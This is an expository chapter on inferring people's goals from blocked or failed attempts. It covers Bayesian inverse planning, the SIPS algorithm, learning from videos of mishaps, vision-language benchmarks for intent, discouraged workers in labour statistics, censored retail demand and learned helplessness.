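In Meltzoff's experiments, the adult failed because a hand slipped or a stick missed, but in a blocked attempt, such as the resident's walk to the closed bridge, every movement may be correct. The best evidence of the person's goal is what they did before they met the obstacle. In inverse planning, the observer uses this evidence by working out, for each possible goal, how likely someone with that goal would be to take the observed steps. The observer then favours the goals that make those steps likely.

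### Bayes' rule over goals

Suppose an observer sees actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$ in states $s_1, \dots, s_n$. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each goal $g$:

$$P(g \mid a_1, \dots, a_n) \propto P(g) \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(a_t \mid s_t, g, b)$$

Here $P(g)$ is the probability the observer gave the goal $g$ beforehand, and $b$ is what the person believes about the world, such as whether the bridge is open.

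Suppose the bridge and the shop lie in opposite directions, and the resident believes the bridge is open. At each step, a resident who wants to reach the market moves towards the bridge with probability 0.8, and one who wants to reach the shop does so with probability 0.2. (With $\beta = 1$, the noisy-rationality formula gives these numbers if the right direction is worth 1.39 more than the wrong one.) Each step towards the bridge therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the market by four.

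| Steps towards the bridge | Odds for the market | Probability of the market |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 64 to 1 | 0.98 |

The resident then finds the bridge closed and walks back to the shop. This barely changes the odds, because the shop is the best remaining option under either goal once the resident knows about the closure, and walking back is therefore about equally likely under both. The observer ends up 98% confident that the resident wanted to reach the market, although the trip ended at the shop.

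### What the resident knew

The result depends on $b$. If the observer wrongly assumes that the resident knew about the closure, someone who wanted to reach the market had no more reason to approach the bridge than someone who wanted the shop. Each step has probability 0.2 under both goals, so the odds stay at 1 to 1.

The observer may also start to believe in a goal that the resident never had. Suppose it initially gave a 1% chance that the resident just wanted a walk by the river, a goal that would give each step towards the bridge a probability of 0.8. After three steps, the 1% rises to 39%. Steinhardt and Evans describe this mistake in the case of the café that has already shut.

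An observer who is unsure what the resident knew can infer the goal and the belief together. The next table starts with equal probabilities for all four combinations of goal and belief. It assumes that a resident who wants to reach the market will head for the shop instead if they know the bridge is closed.

| Goal | Belief about the bridge | Probability of three steps towards it | Probability afterwards |
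|---|---|---|---|
| Market | Open | 0.512 | 0.955 |
| Market | Closed | 0.008 | 0.015 |
| Shop | Open | 0.008 | 0.015 |
| Shop | Closed | 0.008 | 0.015 |

The total probability that the resident's goal was the market is 0.97, so uncertainty about what the resident knew has little effect on the inference here. The steps also suggest that the resident probably thought the bridge was open. But someone who knows the way is closed may never set out, leaving no steps from which to infer a goal.

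### Treating the outcome as the goal

A learner that considers only the outcome makes the opposite inference. Suppose it assumes that the resident was free to buy at either place, and that people buy at the place they prefer with probability 0.8. One purchase at the shop gives odds of 4 to 1 that the resident prefers the shop, and five purchases give odds of 1,024 to 1.

Counting the steps as well doesn't fix this if the learner still treats the purchase as a free choice. The first day then gives odds of 16 to 1 for the market instead of 64 to 1. If the resident goes straight to the shop on the next three days, those purchases alone shift the odds to 4 to 1 for the shop.

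Hindsight relabelling, a reinforcement learning technique, deliberately records each attempt as if the state it reached had been the goal. It helps because a robot rewarded only for reaching its goal learns almost nothing from a long run of failures. After relabelling, a throw that lands a metre past the basket becomes a successful example of throwing to that spot. With enough such examples, the robot learns to reach many places and may then be able to hit the basket.

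This works because the relabelled throw does show how to get the ball to that spot, even though the thrower was aiming elsewhere. Relabelling the resident's trip would turn it into a demonstration of how to reach the shop via the bridge. A robot could use such trips to learn its way around town, but it would need inverse planning to work out where the resident was trying to go.

### Goals the observer knows are out of reach

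The observer may know about the closure even if the resident doesn't. *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* (Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky, 2024) gives the example of a security guard who sees someone on camera approach a locked conference room. The person may be trying to enter the room or heading to a lounge. If they stop for a long time outside the door, the guard may infer that they wanted to go in.

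Zhang and colleagues give unreachable goals a lower prior probability, $P(g)$, because people seldom pursue goals they believe to be impossible. Suppose an observer who knows of the closure starts with odds of 9 to 1 against the market. Three steps towards the bridge still bring the odds to 64 to 9, or about 7 to 1 in its favour. But if the prior is zero, the probability stays at zero however many steps the observer sees. Many planning algorithms have this flaw because they discard unreachable goals at the outset.

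To find out how people handle such cases, Zhang and colleagues showed 95 participants a puzzle game called Sokoban, in which a player pushes a box to a target. Each puzzle had two possible targets, and some targets were unreachable. Before seeing any moves, participants favoured the reachable target over the unreachable one 61% of the time. Once they had seen moves, reachability made little difference. They relied mainly on the moves and to some extent on how long the player paused.

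The participants also played the game themselves. On impossible puzzles, they took about 15 steps on average before giving up. An observer should therefore expect people to take steps towards goals they cannot reach.

### Planning a few steps at a time

People can also block their own way. In the simulated maze game Doors, Keys & Gems, an agent tries to collect one of three gems, and each key opens only one door. An agent that wants a gem behind two doors may use the nearest key on the first door and then be unable to open the second.

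The noisy-rationality model handles such mistakes badly. It scores each action by the return the agent would get if it acted well afterwards. An agent that has wasted the key can never reach the gem, so wasting it has a very low value if the agent wants that gem. The observer therefore concludes that the agent wanted something else.

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) address this problem in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*. They assume that an agent looks only a few steps ahead, carries out that partial plan, and plans again when it reaches the end or something unexpected happens. Each time it plans, it has a random budget of states that it can consider. With the settings in their main experiments, the budget averages 38 states. The agent considers a state $s$ next with probability

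$$P(s) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{c(s) + h(s, g)}{\gamma}\right)$$

where $c(s)$ is the cost of getting to the state, $h(s, g)$ is a rough estimate of the remaining cost to the goal, and $\gamma$ sets how random the search is. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the agent is about 7.4 times as likely to consider a state whose estimated total cost is 0.2 lower. When the budget runs out, the agent heads for the last state it considered.

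The observer runs this model in reverse with an algorithm called Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS):

1. It makes a set of guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan for reaching it.
2. After each new observation, it gives more weight to guesses that predicted what the agent did and less to the others.
3. It extends a guess's plan only when the agent gets past the end of it or into a situation the plan didn't cover.
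4. If a few guesses come to hold most of the weight, it copies the good ones and drops the bad ones. It can also try out new goals and plans close to what it has seen.

The total weight of the guesses that share a goal gives the probability of that goal.

This can handle dead ends because the observer considers what the agent would have planned at the time, even if the plan could not succeed. If the rough estimate of distance ignores doors, opening the first door appears to bring the agent closer to the gem. An agent that stops searching before it accounts for the second door is likely to open the first. When the observer sees this, it raises the probability that the gem is the goal, even though opening the door has put the gem out of reach.

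The model also affects how much repeated steps count. In the market calculation, the resident makes a new, fallible choice at every step. But suppose the resident made a plan once and then followed it. If someone who wants the market makes that plan with probability 0.8, and someone who wants the shop makes it with probability 0.2, the odds favor the market by 4 to 1 after the first step and are still 4 to 1 after the third. The true odds after three steps lie between 4 to 1 and 64 to 1, depending on how often the resident reconsiders.

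Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested SIPS in four simulated settings. In Taxi, a driver takes a passenger across a small grid. In Block Words, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell a word. In Intrusion Detection, an attacker targets a group of servers. The researchers compared SIPS with Bayesian IRL, which uses the noisy-rationality model, and with a version of Bayesian IRL that received all the observed trajectories in advance so it could focus its calculations on the right states. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after seeing three-quarters of a trajectory, and its average computing time per step.

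| Setting | Possible goals | SIPS | Bayesian IRL | Bayesian IRL with advance information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 86%, 0.1 s |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 3 | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7.0 s |
| Block Words | 5 | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2.1 s |
| Intrusion Detection | 20 | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6.0 s |

Ordinary Bayesian IRL did no better than guessing in two of the larger settings because its calculations never finished, so its low scores there aren't evidence against its model of people. The version with advance information is a fairer test of the model, and by this stage it ranked the true goal first more often than SIPS in every setting. But SIPS had been ahead in three of the four settings after a quarter of the trajectory, which matters for a robot meant to help before someone gets stuck.

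SIPS had an advantage with the simulated agents that made mistakes, because they used the same planning model and settings as SIPS. When five people produced the trajectories instead, its accuracy was 79% in Doors, Keys & Gems and 73% in Block Words, still far above chance.

The comparison with human judgement favours SIPS more clearly, although the sample was only eight people. They watched ten trajectories in the maze game, six of which were inefficient or failed, and guessed the goal as each one unfolded. Their average guesses had a correlation of 0.89 with those of SIPS and 0.51 with those of the better-informed version of Bayesian IRL. In one trajectory, the agent turned back to fetch a second key, which suggested that its goal was the blue gem. People and SIPS both switched to blue, but Bayesian IRL continued to favour the yellow gem because it treated the return trip as random steps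 that undid earlier ones.

To apply SIPS to the closed bridge, the observer must also run the planner on the map the resident had in mind. The simulated agents in SIPS know where the doors are but don't plan far enough ahead, whereas the resident falsely believes the bridge is open. An observer who ran the planner on a map with the bridge closed would have to explain the walk as poor planning.

### Mistaken goals, plans and actions

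*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) extends this model to two more kinds of mistake. At each step, the agent may temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one, such as a misspelling of the word it means to spell. It may also carry out an action it didn't plan, such as dropping a block.

These distinctions affect how likely a series of steps is. Alanqary and colleagues give the example of someone who leaves home without their keys. If the person turns back after one step, it was probably a slip, but if they get as far as the bus stop, they probably forgot to plan for the keys. In a model that allows only slips, with a 5% chance of one at each step, three wrong steps in a row have a probability of about 1 in 8,000, whereas a single forgetful plan would explain all three.

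The researchers tested the model against human judgements in Doors, Keys & Gems (18 participants) and Block Words (27 participants). In one maze trajectory, the agent used its key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem and got stuck at the second. People recognised the red gem as the goal as soon as the agent opened the first door, though they could see that it would never reach the gem. The full model also inferred the red gem as the goal at that point. The noisy-rationality model instead lowered the probability of the red gem and raised that of the yellow one, the only gem the agent could still reach without a key.

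In one Block Words trajectory, the agent stacked "paer", then corrected it to "pear". People and the full model both inferred "pear" before the correction. The noisy-rationality model rated "reap" more likely, because the agent could reach that word from "paer" in fewer moves.

Across all trajectories, the full model's inferences correlated with people's judgements at 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 in Block Words, the highest of any model tested. But models without limited planning fitted slightly better when the agent in the maze made slips. In Block Words, the noisy-rationality model also did well on planning mistakes, probably because the agent could undo them in one or two moves, so they looked like slips.

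The researchers chose each model's settings to match the same judgements they then used to score it, and they designed the trajectories to contain particular mistakes. However, the full model kept most of its advantage across other settings, and the results support the claim that people allow for more than random slips.

People can sometimes infer someone's goal without identifying the mistake that person made. Participants noticed 81% of the mistakes in the maze and 70% in Block Words, but they identified slips correctly only 20% of the time.

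### Learning from videos of failure

All these methods start with a map, a list of possible goals and a clean record of each action, none of which a video provides. Epstein and Vondrick (2020), in *Learning Goals from Failure*, trained a neural network on Oops!, a collection of videos of people's mishaps labeled with the moment things go wrong. They hypothesized that a model that sees only successful actions can't learn to distinguish an action from its goal, because the two always occur together.

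The network converts each one-second clip into a list of numbers, then adjusts these numbers based on the other clips, so that a whole video becomes a path. The researchers train it to classify each clip as coming before, during or after the moment of failure, and to detect when they have swapped parts of a video or inserted part of another. They give it no descriptions of goals during this training.

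On new videos, the network classified clips as coming before, during or after the failure with 77.9% accuracy, compared with 64.0% for a network first trained on Kinetics, a large set of labelled successful actions. It was slightly worse than the Kinetics network at locating the failure to within a second (72.4% against 75.9%).

To test whether the network had learned about goals, Epstein and Vondrick asked crowd workers to describe the goal and what went wrong in several thousand videos. They reduced each answer to a subject, a verb and an object, such as "athlete wins game". They then froze the network and trained a simple decoder to predict the words for the goal from clips before the failure, and the words for the mishap from clips after it. The table shows how often the decoder's top prediction was right.

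| Features given to the decoder | Verb | Object | All three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network, trained on failures | 29.7% | 45.0% | 3.3% |
| Single clips only, trained on failures | 26.4% | 44.7% | 2.9% |
| Trained on successful actions | 27.3% | 36.0% | 2.1% |
| Random features | 22.7% | 44.8% | 1.4% |

The full network did best by small margins, but it predicted objects no better than random features did. With five guesses for the whole phrase, the network trained on successful actions scored 16.5%, compared with 14.4% for the full network. The scores combine goals and mishaps, so they don't measure how well the network identified goals alone.

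Epstein and Vondrick also ran a test that comes closer to inferring an unachieved goal. They gradually adjusted the part of the path after the failure until the network classified it as intentional, while keeping it consistent with what came before. After this correction, the goal appeared among the decoder's top five predictions 1.6 percentage points more often, and the mishap appeared 3.3 points less often. The same procedure changed the predictions far less when applied to the other networks. The direction of the changes supports their hypothesis, but the changes are small, so the method is still far from inferring goals reliably.

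### Completing a failed attempt

Vision-language models, which take images and text as input, can describe a likely goal without special training. *TRACK-AND-COMPLETE* (Idrees and Choi, 2026) uses one to teach a simulated humanoid robot from a single video of a person's failed attempt. The method copies the useful part of the attempt and replaces the rest, whereas Grollman and Billard's robot searched for movements unlike the failed ones.

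A program first reconstructs the person's movements in three dimensions and adapts them to the robot's body. GPT-5 then infers the intended outcome from video frames and writes three candidate reward functions for achieving it. It also estimates a time range for the point of no return, the last moment when the person's movement is still worth following.

Training combines two rewards:

$$r_t = r_{\text{task}}(s_t) + \lambda_t\, r_{\text{track}}(s_t, \hat{s}_t)$$

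The first is for achieving the outcome, and the second is for matching the person's position and movement, $\hat{s}_t$. The weight $\lambda_t$ starts at 0.5 and falls to zero just before a release time, which is drawn at random from GPT-5's range during training. After that, the robot no longer sees the person's movements and has to finish the task alone.

Idrees and Choi chose six videos from Oops! and trained a separate policy for each.

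| Task | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Football | The ball enters the goal and the robot stays upright | 100% |
| Walking on a log | The robot travels at least 1 metre without falling | 100% |
| Kicking a target | The foot hits it at 2 metres per second or more and the robot stays upright | 99.3% |
| Jumping onto a box | Both feet are on top and the robot stays upright | 75.8% |
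| Handstand | The robot holds the position for half a second | 56.3% |
| Backflip | The robot turns fully upside down, then lands on both feet | 41.7% |

Robots trained only on the task reward never succeeded at any of the six tasks. They usually stayed on their feet but didn't learn how to do the task. The person's failed attempt therefore supplied movements that a description of the goal did not, such as the run-up to a kick or the crouch before a jump.

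Even when the goal is clear, the reward or the chosen point of no return can be wrong. GPT-5's reward for the backflip gave turning upside down a weight of only 0.05, so a robot that stopped following the person early jumped backwards and landed without flipping. An attempt can stay useful after it visibly starts to fail. For the handstand, GPT-5 placed the point of no return at about 2.5 to 2.8 seconds, when the attempt began to look like a failure, but the robot did best when it followed the person until about 6.7 seconds, because by then the movement had brought it upside down onto its hands.

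These results are weaker evidence about inferring goals than about learning movements. Idrees and Choi selected videos with a useful beginning and an outcome the robot could achieve in simulation, and they did not score GPT-5's guesses about the goal separately. They wrote the success tests themselves and kept the candidate reward with the highest success rate, so the choice among the model's proposals depended partly on their own view of the goal. Some of the inference was also easy, since most viewers would agree about what someone running at a box is trying to do.

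### How well vision-language models read intentions

Tests of vision-language models provide some indirect evidence about their ability to read failed attempts. *Black Swan* (2024) shows a model the beginning and end of each of 1,655 videos from Oops! and asks what happened in between. GPT-4o chose the right explanation out of three 65.1% of the time, while a person who answered 150 of the questions scored 90.0%. When shown the whole video, GPT-4o chose the right description 79.3% of the time and the person 95.3%. The model therefore had trouble both filling in a missing event and understanding one it could see. The test doesn't measure goal inference directly, because someone can know that a skateboarder fell without knowing which trick they were attempting.

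Gu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning*, asked 8,000 questions about movement and purpose in everyday videos. The best of 27 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 57.3%, while 11 people averaged 90.6%. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the gap may now be smaller.

For 200 of the questions, Gu and colleagues also tested whether seven models could recognise something in the video that they needed for the answer. Six of the models could do so 70% to 86% of the time, far more often than they answered the original question correctly. For those six, much of the difficulty lay in using what they saw. In 50 pairs of questions about the same videos, inferring intentions was not clearly harder or easier than predicting physical events or tracking movement.

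*CogToM* (Tong, Yue et al., 2026) includes a written version of Meltzoff's task among 46 tests of how well language models understand other minds. The best of 22 models scored above 80% across all the tests. But text makes the inference easier, because a description such as "her hand slipped" already implies that the person was trying to hold on. Meltzoff's children had to work this out from the movement.

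People also do better than models at inferring goals from wearable cameras and microphones. *Embodied AI Agents* reports one such test, published in 2025, in which people chose the right goal from a list 93% of the time and the best model did so 84% of the time. Models that had to describe the goal in their own words produced a relevant one only 55% of the time. The 55% figure is a better guide to real use, where nobody supplies a list that includes the right answer.

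Missing information can cause errors that look like poor reasoning. *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (2025) describes a man who said he was looking for his keys, but the speech transcript was empty and the model got his goal wrong. Someone who can't find their keys may give no clear sign of what they want apart from what they say.

A direct test of blocked attempts would stop each video before the outcome, so that a model couldn't use the result as a substitute for the goal. *EgoIntent* (2026) cuts its videos this way, using 3,014 short steps from everyday tasks. For each step, a model has to say what the person is trying to do, why, and what they will do next. Applying the same design to attempts that later fail would show whether a model can infer the goal without seeing the failure.

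### When a familiar script supplies the wrong goal

Epstein and Vondrick open their paper with a picture of someone heating a wine bottle with a blowtorch. Viewers correctly infer that the person wants to open the bottle, despite the unusual method, because they know what people normally do with wine bottles. The same knowledge would mislead them if the person wanted to see whether the glass would crack.

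The market example shows why more observation may not help. Suppose that 19 in 20 people who walk towards the bridge on market day are going to the market, and the rest want to photograph the bridge. The odds start at 19 to 1 for the market. Because both groups take each step with probability 0.8, the odds stay the same however many steps the observer sees.

The person's behaviour at the obstacle is more informative. Suppose a shopper would stay at the closed bridge for ten minutes with probability 0.05, and a photographer with probability 0.8. A stay of that length reduces the odds to 19 to 16 in favour of shopping. Suppose also that a shopper would then go home without visiting the shop with probability 0.2, and a photographer with probability 0.8. If the person does so, the odds become 64 to 19 in favour of photography. For a photographer, the closed bridge was not an obstacle and the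 trip was a success. A learner that had already labelled it a failed trip to the market would have no reason to consider this explanation.

The learner also has to include photography among the possible goals. A learner that considers only the market and the shop will still reach odds of 64 to 1 for the market after three steps, but those odds only compare the two goals, and both could be wrong. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) avoid a fixed list by generating possible goals from what an agent has done so far, then checking them by inverse planning. In a word-stacking task, this method predicted people's guesses better than exact calculation over hundreds of goals. It also reproduced people's errors when the first few blocks suggested the wrong word. People evidently also rely on familiar patterns, and can miss a goal because they never think of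 it.

Language models can suggest far more goals than anyone could list by hand, but they may favour common ones. *Seeing vs. Believing* (2026), which tests open-source models on pictures of counter-intuitive actions, names one type of error "Statistical Frequency Bias". In an example from *IntentQA* (2026), a language model working from a written caption decided that a girl had made a low movement to balance herself. She had fallen, but the caption didn't make this clear, and the model gave a sensible purpose to an accident.

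The tests based on Oops! can't measure this problem, because their answers come from outside observers. Crowd workers wrote Epstein and Vondrick's goal descriptions, and Idrees and Choi decided what each person was attempting. If someone in a video wanted something unusual, the observers would probably have written down the usual goal, and a model that made the same mistake would have received full marks. In a better test, people would record their goals, including some unusual ones, before they start, and the experimenters would then block their attempts.

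## Wants that people cannot or do not try to satisfy

Many people who want something never try to get it, because they already know about an obstacle or think success is too unlikely to be worth the effort. A failed attempt is evidence of how much someone wanted a goal, but if nobody tried, behaviour alone may provide no evidence that anyone wanted it.

### A model of trying

Suppose that a person tries for a goal when

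$$pV > c$$

Here $V$ is how much better off the person expects to be with the goal than without it, $p$ is the person's estimate of the chance of success, and $c$ is the cost of trying. If $V = 10$ and $c = 2$, a person who estimates $p$ at 0.5 tries, because $pV = 5$ is more than the cost. If the estimate is 0.1, $pV$ is only 1, so the person doesn't try, despite wanting the goal just as much.

An attempt implies that $V > c/p$, so an observer who sees a person try at a believed chance of 0.5 can infer that the goal is worth more than 4 to that person. This lower bound is the same whether the attempt succeeds or fails, because the person decided to try before knowing the outcome.

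If a person doesn't try to reach a goal, that sets an upper bound instead on how much the goal is worth to them. If they believe their chance of success is 0.5, the goal is worth no more than 4, but at 0.1 it could be worth up to 20, and at zero there is no limit. For example, a resident who knows that the bridge is closed walks straight to the shop whichever place they prefer.

The same holds if people choose noisily. Suppose the goal is worth either 10 or 1 to someone, trying subtracts 2 from their payoff, and the noisy-rationality formula with $\beta = 1$ gives the chance that they try.

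| Believed chance of success | Chance of trying if the value is 10 | Chance of trying if the value is 1 | What an attempt suggests | What no attempt suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.18 | Strong want, 5.2 to 1 | Weak want, 17 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.13 | Strong want, 2.1 to 1 | Weak want, 1.2 to 1 |
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 | Nothing | Nothing |

These inferences depend on what the person believed. If someone attempts a crossing that succeeds one time in ten, and knows those odds, reaching the other side must be worth more than 20 to them. If they instead believe they have a 90% chance, it need only be worth more than 2.2. People who attempt unlikely things are often too optimistic about the odds, so an observer who uses the real odds will overestimate how much they care.

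The gain from reaching a goal also depends on the alternative. If a resident values the market at 10 and the shop at 7, reaching the market gains them 3. An even chance of that gain is worth 1.5, which is less than the 2 they would lose by trying. A neighbour who values the market equally but the shop at only 4 would set out, because an even chance of gaining 6 is worth 3. The neighbour's attempt is therefore evidence of how much they value the shop as well as the market.

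As people learn about an obstacle, they stop trying, so there are fewer failed attempts to learn from. Their wants are therefore hardest to infer when the obstacle has existed for years.

### A feature that never varies

Rankings have a similar blind spot, because they can't reveal the weight of something that is the same in every run. The reason lies in T-REX's loss, which depends only on the difference between two runs' predicted returns. If the reward is linear, that difference is

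$$\hat J(\tau_j) - \hat J(\tau_i) = \sum_k w_k\big(\Phi_{jk} - \Phi_{ik}\big)$$

where $\Phi_{jk}$ is the total amount of feature $k$ in run $j$. If every run contains the same amount of a feature, its term is zero in every pair, and the loss is the same for every possible weight on it.

Suppose a resident ranks three days when the bridge was closed. On the worst day they stayed at home. On the middle day they walked 3 kilometres and bought food at the shop, and on the best day they bought the same food but walked only 1 kilometre. A weight of 5 on visiting the shop and −1 on each kilometre walked gives returns of 0, 2 and 4, which fits the ranking. No day included a visit to the market, so a weight of 10, 0 or −10 on market visits fits equally well.

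When the bridge reopens, a market visit with a 2-kilometre walk has a return of 8, −2 or −12, depending on that weight, so it could be better than every day in the ranking or worse than all of them.

A linear learner that starts with all its weights at zero will leave the market's weight at zero, because no comparison changes it. That zero is only the starting value, so it isn't evidence that the resident is indifferent to the market. The neural network that Brown and colleagues train has no separate weight for the market, so its reward for a place absent from the training data depends on how it generalises from other scenes. Cutting the runs into snippets doesn't help, since the market is absent from every snippet too.

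A person could still rank a described day that nobody can currently live through, such as one with a visit to the market. That would make the feature vary, but the evidence would come from the person's answer to a hypothetical question rather than from what they did under the constraint.

### When the best available counts as optimal

Kim and colleagues measure suboptimality against the best outcome the environment allows, so the measure excludes anything a constraint makes unattainable. Suppose the market is worth 10 and the shop 6. A resident who buys at the shop has a suboptimality of 4 if the bridge to the market is open, but zero if it is closed.

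The resident is 4 short of what they wanted in both cases. The full shortfall has two parts:

$$\underbrace{\max_{\text{open}} r\cdot d - \max_{\text{closed}} r\cdot d}_{\text{loss from the constraint}} \;+\; \underbrace{\max_{\text{closed}} r\cdot d - r\cdot d_k}_{\text{suboptimality}}$$

Here $d_k$ is what the resident did, and each maximum is taken over everything the resident could do with the bridge open or closed. A declared bound on suboptimality limits only the second part. Even perfect demonstrators can't reveal the first part, because while the bridge is closed they all do the same thing, however much they value the market.

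Using the wrong map is worse because it can rule out the true reward. If the learner's model shows the bridge as open and someone labels the resident optimal, the learner must infer that the shop is worth at least as much as the market. Kim and colleagues list resource constraints alongside limited skill as reasons why demonstrators are imperfect. Whether a lack of resources raises the measured suboptimality depends on what the environment model includes. For example, a courier without a car may be optimal if the model includes only footpaths, but far from optimal if it includes driving on roads.

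### People who want a job but have stopped looking

A record of attempts can miss many wants, as labour statistics show. In the United States, people without a job normally count as unemployed only if they have actively looked for work in the past four weeks and could start a job. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) reports 7.1 million unemployed people in October 2026, and another 6.0 million outside the labour force who wanted a job.

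The bureau identifies the second group through survey questions. Its guide to the survey, *How the Government Measures Unemployment*, lists four questions for people outside the labour force: whether they currently want a job, why they have not been looking, whether they looked in the past 12 months, and whether they could have started a job last week. In October, 1.6 million people wanted a job, could have started one, and had looked in the past 12 months but not in the past month. The bureau calls them marginally attached to the labour force.

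Of these, 448,000 were discouraged workers, who had stopped looking for reasons such as:

- they believed there was no job for them in their area or line of work;
- they had failed to find one before;
- they lacked the training or experience;
- they expected employers to reject them because of age or some other form of discrimination.

All these reasons concern the chance of success, $p$, not how much the person wants a job. But the definition requires a fairly recent attempt, so it excludes someone who gave up two years ago and someone who never looked because they felt sure of rejection. Most of the 6.0 million were not marginally attached, because they had not searched recently enough or could not start work.

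Employed people can have unmet wants too. In October, 4.8 million Americans worked part time because their employer had cut their hours or they couldn't find a full-time job. Another 22.7 million worked part time for other reasons. A learner given only hours worked would infer the same preference for both groups.

Whether someone counts as trying depends partly on convention. Jones and Riddell (2016) point out in *Unemployment, Marginal Attachment and Labour Force Participation* that Canada counts people whose only job search is reading advertisements as unemployed, while the United States does not. Under this and other American definitions, Canada's unemployment rate from 2007 to 2013 would have been about 0.9 percentage points lower.

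People can say they want a job without meaning it, so researchers have compared these answers with what people did next. *Generalized Matching Functions and Resource Utilization Indices for the Labor Market* (Hornstein and Kudlyak, 2017) tracked Americans from month to month in survey records from 1994 to 2016. People who had been unemployed for up to 26 weeks had about a 30% chance of being in work a month later. Compared with them, people who wanted a job but had not been looking were about half as likely to be in work a month later, and people who said they didn't want a job, and were neither retired nor disabled, were about a quarter as likely.

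The order stayed the same in recessions, although everyone's chances fell. Jones and Riddell also found that, in both countries, people who wanted work but weren't searching moved between employment, unemployment and inactivity differently from both the unemployed and those who wanted no job. The question therefore provides information that is missing from the record of job searches.

Whether people find a job doesn't measure how much they want one, because it also depends on their skills, health and local employers. Discouraged workers were about as likely to find work as others who wanted a job without looking for one, so knowing why they weren't looking did little to help predict whether they would find work. Hornstein and Kudlyak also found that people in the wider group were four to five times as likely to move to another category of non-employment as into a job. Many of them may have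 started looking again.

*Discouraged Workers?* uses a stricter test of whether someone cannot find work or will not accept what is on offer. It applies a model of job search to the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans. Only half of the older people who searched for a job got one, but some may have searched less hard, fallen ill or held out for higher pay. The paper estimates that about 13% of older searchers became discouraged, meaning that they would have worked at the going wage but couldn't find a job. This figure is not comparable with the bureau's count, which depends on the reasons people give, not the wage they would accept.

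### Sales lost to empty shelves

A shop's sales records have the same gap, because they don't count the people who came for a product after it sold out. In *Retail Out-of-Stocks*, Gruen, Corsten and Bharadwaj (2002) estimated that an average of 8.3% of products were out of stock worldwide. When shoppers couldn't find what they wanted, 31% bought it at another shop, 45% bought a substitute, 15% waited and 9% bought nothing. The first shop's records for that day include only the substitutes, listed as ordinary purchases.

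Statisticians treat a sold-out day as a censored observation, meaning that they know only a minimum. If a shop stocks $s$ loaves and sells them all, demand was at least $s$. For a possible average demand $\lambda$, the probability of the records is

$$L(\lambda) = \prod_{\text{bread left over}} P(D = \text{sales} \mid \lambda)\;\prod_{\text{sold out}} P(D \ge s \mid \lambda)$$

where $D$ is the day's demand. The best estimate is the $\lambda$ that makes this largest.

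Suppose a shop stocks 10 loaves a day and sells 7, 9, 10, 10 and 10. Average sales are 9.2. Leaving out the three sold-out days lowers the average to 8, which is a worse estimate of demand because bread runs out on the busiest days. If demand follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent arrivals, the formula gives an average demand of about 10.8, so the shop is losing roughly 1.6 sales a day.

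Demand estimates must also correct for substitution. *Estimating Primary Demand for Substitutable Products from Sales Transaction Data* (Vulcano, van Ryzin and Ratliff, 2012) does this by combining sales with records of what was available and an estimate of the shop's market share. It uses a choice formula equivalent to the noisy-rationality model, with only the products in stock as options.

For example, suppose 100 customers arrive while both white and brown bread are in stock, and 50 choose white, 25 choose brown and 25 leave. The formula predicts that if white sells out, 50 out of 100 customers will buy brown and 50 will leave. Half of those buying brown would have preferred white. A learner that ignored the empty shelf would conclude that brown bread had become twice as popular.

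Conlon and Mortimer created such shortages deliberately for *Effects of Product Availability* (2010). They removed best-selling snacks from vending machines and found that many customers switched to other products. An experiment like this is better evidence than ordinary stock records, because products usually run out when demand is unusually high.

All these methods rely on periods when the product was available, or on an assumption that links it to other products. If a shop has never sold rye bread, there are no sold-out days to correct for. A model may estimate demand for rye from the features it shares with other loaves, but it can't learn from sales how much people want what is unique to rye. The missing market visits in the resident's ranking pose the same problem.

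### Giving up the attempt and losing the want

In the cases so far, people still wanted the goal but had less chance of reaching it. People may also stop trying because they no longer want the goal, which looks the same from outside.

Seligman and Maier (1967) studied giving up in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*. Eight dogs in a harness received electric shocks that they could end by pressing a panel with their heads. Another eight received shocks of the same length but could not end them, and eight more received no shocks. A day later, each dog had ten trials in a box where it could escape a shock by jumping over a barrier. Six of the eight dogs that had been unable to end the earlier shocks failed to escape on at least nine trials. Only one of the dogs without earlier shocks failed that often, and none of the dogs that had been able to end them did.

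Seligman and Maier proposed that the dogs had learned that nothing they did made a difference, which they called learned helplessness. In the model of trying, $p$ had fallen to around zero. The dogs probably still minded the shocks, and a later experiment supports this. In *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog* (1968), Seligman, Maier and Geer dragged passive dogs across the box on a leash until they began to escape by themselves. Showing a dog that crossing works raises $p$, but the dog will then try to cross only if it still wants to escape.

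Half a century later, Maier and Seligman reversed part of the theory. *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (2016) draws on brain studies, mostly in rats, to argue that passivity is the default, unlearned response to prolonged shocks. An animal remains passive unless it learns that it has control, in which case circuits in the prefrontal cortex suppress the passive response.

Under the original theory, a passive animal has come to believe that trying is useless, and an observer could at least infer that belief. Under the revised theory, the animal may have no such belief. In that case, it is wrong to model the animal as weighing costs against chances of success, and its passivity is poor evidence of what it expects or wants.

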